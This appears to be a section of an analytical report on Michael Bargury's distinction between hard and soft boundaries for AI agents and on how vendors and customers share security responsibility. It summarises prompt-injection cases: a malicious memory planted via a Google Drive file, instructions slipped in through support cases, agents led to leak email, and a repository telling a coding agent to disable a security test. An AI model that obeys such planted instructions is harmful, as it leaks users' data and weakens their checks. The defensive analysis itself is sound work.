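Vendors fixed most of these flaws one at a time, and researchers kept finding more. Bargury expected this because, he argued, the industry was relying on the wrong kind of protection. He made this argument in Zenity Labs' *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI* in 2025, shortly after OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own web browser.

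### Hard and soft boundaries

In Bargury's terms, a hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces, so an attacker can get past it only by finding a bug. A soft boundary depends on a model doing what its developer trained or told it to do, such as ignoring instructions it finds in a document.

Programming frameworks already provide hard boundaries against SQL injection by neutralising user input before it reaches the database. An equivalent boundary for agents would guarantee that instructions hidden in a document cannot make an agent use another tool. Bargury thinks nobody can build that guarantee into the model itself, because a language model mixes together everything it reads. Someone who watches an agent open a file and then search the web cannot tell whether the file caused the search.

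Developers therefore train models to resist hostile instructions, or use a second model to check incoming documents for such instructions. Bargury accepts that this helps. ChatGPT once refused to store a malicious memory he had tried to plant through a Google Drive document. But he objects that these soft boundaries work only most of the time, and that "Hackers don’t care about what happens most of the time."

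Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of catching each hostile email, independent of the others. An attacker who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. With 500, the chance is above 99%. A real attacker may do better, because they can see which emails failed and reword them.

Bargury goes further and says a soft boundary will always have a counter-example. He does not prove this, and he acknowledges the best argument against it, which is that AI companies may eventually build models that can enforce a soft boundary strictly. Test scores were already rising when he wrote. A customer might reasonably accept a failure rate of one in a billion, if anyone could measure it against attackers who adapt. He doesn't claim hard boundaries are perfect, but when one fails, the vendor can fix the bug that let the attacker through.

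This distinction is a problem for the cloud model, which makes the vendor responsible for bugs and the customer for settings. When an attacker persuades a model to ignore its training, there may be no bug for the vendor to fix and no setting for the customer to correct. Bargury describes such a bypass as "the system working as intended", which is awkwardly close to the defence Zenity accused vendors of using.

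### Limits that vendors built and removed

Bargury says vendors can put a hard boundary around a model, though he thinks nobody can put one inside it. Microsoft 365 Copilot could start a web search because of something it had read in a company's files. Microsoft could instead have used a separate agent that couldn't search the web to read the files.

He also found hard boundaries already in use. Einstein displayed customer records in a fixed panel and did not feed them back to the model. ChatGPT checked an image's web address before loading it, because an attacker can put stolen data in the address. Bargury added "Until someone finds a bypass" to both examples, and his own team got instructions into Einstein through support cases that same summer.

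He complains that vendors had been removing such limits under market pressure. Anthropic had been reluctant to let its model Claude browse the web, Microsoft had stripped out links that Copilot generated, and OpenAI had kept its browsing agent, Operator, in a separate experimental interface. All three companies had dropped these limits by the time he wrote. He gives no evidence of their reasons, though competition is a plausible one.

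Vendors have also added hard boundaries. In an abstract for the LABScon security conference, Bargury credited the makers of some browser agents with adding filters and human reviews that made his attacks much harder, although he still found ways around them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, reports in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that some developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed.

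### His advice to companies in 2026

Bargury spoke at the RSA Conference, a large security event in San Francisco, on 23 March 2026. His abstract, which appears in Zenity's *RSA Conference 2026*, offered "practical advice on building hard boundaries to protect the enterprise," so this time he was asking customers to build them.

The fullest account of that advice is second-hand. The Daily Perspective's *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026), an AI-written article, draws on an interview he gave to the technology site The Register. In the interview, he said that "AI is just gullible" and that he now preferred to describe prompt injection as persuasion. The article advises companies to write code that prevents an agent from sending out any sensitive information it reads, and to restrict the operations that each tool offers the agent.

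A company that programs its own agents can do this, but a maker in Copilot Studio can do it only where Microsoft provides a suitable setting. The advice therefore leaves vendors with most of their responsibility.

Zenity has since put more emphasis on the customer's role. The abstract for a 2026 talk on browser agents, in Zenity's *Black Hat USA*, claims that "code-enforced boundaries beat model training every time" and promises protective steps with "no vendor patch required." "Every time" is stronger than anything in Bargury's essay, where he accepts that attackers will get past some hard boundaries.

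### A reconstruction of his division

Bargury does not appear to have said directly how the shared responsibility model should apply to agents. His 2025 essay breaks off mid-sentence, apparently as a joke, just as he promises a simple solution. Dark Reading, his old outlet, took up the question that October in *AI Agent Security* (2025). A summary of the article in IPV Security's *Using AI Agents?* gives the usual cloud answer, that the provider secures the infrastructure and the customer controls access. The summary does not mention Bargury.

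His complaints and advice do imply a division. The one in this table is a reconstruction, and he has not endorsed it.

| Duty | Who would owe it | Basis in what Bargury has said |
|---|---|---|
| Safe default settings | Vendor | He blamed Copilot Studio's defaults for making leaks likely |
| Enforced limits on how data moves through the product | Vendor | He wrote that Microsoft could have designed Copilot differently |
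| Controls and records that customers need to protect themselves | Vendor | He complained in 2022 that administrators could not see what makers had built |
| Limits on each agent's data, tools and users | Customer | He gave this advice in 2024 and again in 2026 |
| An inventory of agents, and monitoring | Customer | He told customers to keep full visibility and check their logs |
| Hard boundaries in agents that the customer programs | Customer | He offered this advice at RSA |

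The vendor's duty to limit data movement is the conclusion that goes furthest beyond what Bargury said. He said that Microsoft could have built Copilot another way, not that it had to. But his account of hard boundaries supports the stronger claim, because he wrote that they require full knowledge of the system around the model. With a finished product such as Copilot, only the vendor has that knowledge or can change the design.

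He has also complained that vendors withhold information. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign, but did not publish the technical traces that would help others recognise them. Bargury wrote on his website, mbgsec, that as a result "you and I cannot defend our own orgs from this attacker." The attackers used Claude as a tool and had not hijacked a customer's agent, but customers can hardly monitor for an attack if the only company that has seen it withholds the details.

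### The storage bucket and the agent

In 2017 Deep Root Analytics exposed the records of 198 million American voters through a misconfigured bucket, a container for files on Amazon's S3 storage service. S3 had the necessary access controls, but the company had not turned them on. Pik (2026) recounts the case in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained* to introduce a similar division of responsibility for agents.

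The comparison with storage buckets depends on the customer having a setting that works. Once a customer blocks public access to a bucket, a stranger cannot get in by phrasing the request more cleverly. Bargury himself uses buckets to illustrate hard boundaries, because Amazon offers a tool that can check whether any route leads from the public internet to a bucket. Customers have no equivalent setting that makes an agent's model reliably ignore planted instructions. The available settings can only keep certain people or text away from the agent, or limit what it can do once someone has fooled it.

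Those settings are sometimes enough. Jill's expenses agent was much like an open bucket, and requiring a login would have shut strangers out. The customer-service replica could not shut strangers out because it had to read their emails, but it only needed to send messages to the company's own representatives. A rule limiting its outgoing email to company addresses would have blocked the theft Zenity demonstrated, with little effect on the service, if the platform let the customer enforce such a rule.

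It is fair to blame the customer's configuration when a working setting existed, the customer could reasonably have known about it, and the agent could still do its job with the setting on. Deep Root seems to meet that standard, but a case where the customer was told to disconnect the data source that made the agent useful does not.

Cloud providers have also accepted duties beyond the original division. Around 2021, Google Cloud introduced "shared fate", in which providers help customers secure their systems through better defaults and tools, according to PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*. PointGuard AI also sells agent security, but the precedent supports Bargury's case on defaults.

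### Four divisions published in 2026

OpenAI agrees with much of Bargury's technical argument. Its *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies to assume that anything an agent retrieves may be hostile, and warns that "Instructions alone are a weak defense." In one example, a coding agent finds instructions in a code repository to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. The company can impose this hard boundary itself because it controls the repository.

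But OpenAI says that whoever deployed the agent ultimately "remains responsible for the outcome." When a provider runs the agent platform, it often becomes responsible for securing the service and its infrastructure, while the customer still decides what the agent may access and when a person must approve its actions. This division is hard to apply to the ChatGPT attack, in which the customer only connected Google Drive, as OpenAI intended.

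According to Pik, Anthropic's research paper *Trustworthy Agents in Practice* divides agent security into four layers: the model, the "harness" of instructions and controls around it, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Pik assigns the first to the model provider and the other three to the deploying organisation. In the sentence he quotes, Anthropic warns that a poor harness, tool or environment can undermine a good model, but does not say who is responsible for them. Pik's company sells protection for those three layers. His assignment of responsibility also fits finished products poorly, because a vendor such as Cursor writes much of the harness itself.

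The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, divides responsibility more finely. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) considers a prompt injection that makes a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal data. Under the framework, the model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility, and the platform provider for isolating customers from one another. The application developer is responsible for input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot may access.

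On a low-code platform, however, the application developer may be a finance employee like Jill. CoSAI would then make that employee accountable for checking hostile input, which is more than Bargury asked of makers even in 2021. CoSAI also gives companies that provide agent platforms primary responsibility for safety controls around the use of tools, which is closer to the reconstruction. In the replica's case, Microsoft would have primary responsibility for controlling what the agent could do with email.

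The last of the four comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. The abstract of its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner" who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions." In most companies, the owner would presumably be the customer. Vendors can still have duties under this scheme, but the owner could not escape accountability by blaming a vendor.

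| Division | Default settings | Prompt injection | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not mentioned in its split of duties | Customer limits what a fooled agent can do | Customer grants them; a platform that handles credentials enforces the access |
| Anthropic, as Pik reads it | Customer checks what the vendor ships | Provider trains the model; customer secures everything around it | Customer |
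| CoSAI | Absent from the duties it lists for each party | Model provider, platform provider, developer and customer each own part | Developer builds the controls; customer decides what data the agent may reach |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Not mentioned in the abstract | Not mentioned in the abstract | Agent owner is accountable for the resulting actions |

The main gap is that neither OpenAI's split nor CoSAI's lists of duties makes anyone responsible for choosing safe default settings. Defaults were central to Bargury's complaint about Copilot Studio. Pik comes closest when he tells customers to check whether the defaults their vendor shipped last week still do what they expect.

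The Frontier Model Forum leaves a similar gap. It expects model developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection, and it points deployers towards fixed software controls such as restricted permissions and isolated environments. Companies that sell platforms for building agents fit best under "tooling and harness providers", a group the Forum defines without listing any duties. In Bargury's examples, these companies are often best placed to build a hard boundary.

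### What only the customer knows

A vendor cannot tell whether a spreadsheet holds lunch orders or salaries, or how much risk a particular hospital will accept to answer patients faster. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, describes their task as making the risk from agents "legible and bounded" so that the company can deliberately accept what it can manage. This is a strong reason to let customers decide what an agent may access, and the reconstructed division lets them.

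It is a poor reason for an open default. Microsoft could have initially kept strangers out of Jill's agent without knowing what was in her folder, and a customer who wanted a public agent could have opened it. Customers also cannot deliberately accept a risk that nobody has explained to them.

Bargury's division of responsibility is harder to apply to agents that work across several companies' products. He says hard boundaries work best when the customer commits to one vendor's system. In the Cursor attack, probably only the customer could have seen the whole route the hostile text took. Zenity uses this problem to sell its product, arguing that enforcing policy separately on each platform does not scale.

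### The cost of hard boundaries

Bargury concedes that hard boundaries "nerf the agent", and compares them to a surgeon removing a whole organ as a precaution. For example, if Copilot could not search the web after reading a company file, it could not compare the prices in that file with a competitor's. The Frontier Model Forum likewise warns that fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well.

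The narrower the limit, the less an agent loses. Restricting a support agent's email to colleagues, for example, removes much less than banning email. Bargury said in November 2025, while discussing a different problem, that simple agents using two or three tools are the most common kind. If he is right, many companies could close the dangerous routes without losing much.

More elaborate designs may reduce this drawback further. The Forum describes one called CaMeL, which turns a user's request into a restricted computer program and runs it in software that tracks where each piece of data came from. This prevents untrusted text from silently taking over the agent's commands. Because the tracking happens outside the model, CaMeL avoids the difficulty Bargury sees in tracing data inside one.

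Human approval is another way to keep an agent's abilities while limiting the danger, but people may stop paying attention. Pik cites Anthropic's finding that developers approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests, and concludes that the developers were not reading them. The figure alone does not show that, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Even a perfect limit on data movement would not stop every attack. "You can manipulate decisions by manipulating data, keeping instructions intact," Bargury wrote on mbgsec. False bank details like those in the Gemini attack cause harm without any data leaving the company, so customers would still need another way to check payment details.

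### Zenity's interest and the F5 deal

Zenity sells the controls that customers would need if vendors' own protections fell short. Its software finds a company's agents, flags excessive permissions and blocks actions that break the company's rules, according to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026). Zenity has also used Bargury's technical term, "hard boundaries", to market its product for Microsoft's agent-building platform Foundry, as Enterprise Security Tech reported.

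Gordon (2026) reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* that Zenity raised $125 million in August 2026. On 3 December, the network and security company F5 announced that it would buy Zenity for about $700 million. Deutscher put that price at $200 million above Zenity's previous valuation. F5 plans to complete the purchase by April 2027. As a co-founder, Bargury presumably stands to gain.

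That gives him more reason to emphasise how badly vendors protect their customers than to demand that vendors fix the problem themselves, because Zenity would have less to sell if they did. Readers therefore have more reason to be wary of Zenity's estimates of the danger, or its recommendations to buy a separate security product, than of Bargury's requests that Microsoft make a default safer. Zenity's product also relies partly on AI models to catch malicious activity, and by his own definition that part is a soft boundary.

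His technical findings do not depend on his motives. Microsoft confirmed the Copilot Studio attack and paid for the report, and OpenAI blocked the injection his team had used on ChatGPT. OpenAI, which has no interest in promoting Zenity, also tells companies to put enforceable limits around their agents. Zenity's estimates of how many agents are exposed deserve more caution because outsiders cannot easily repeat the counts.
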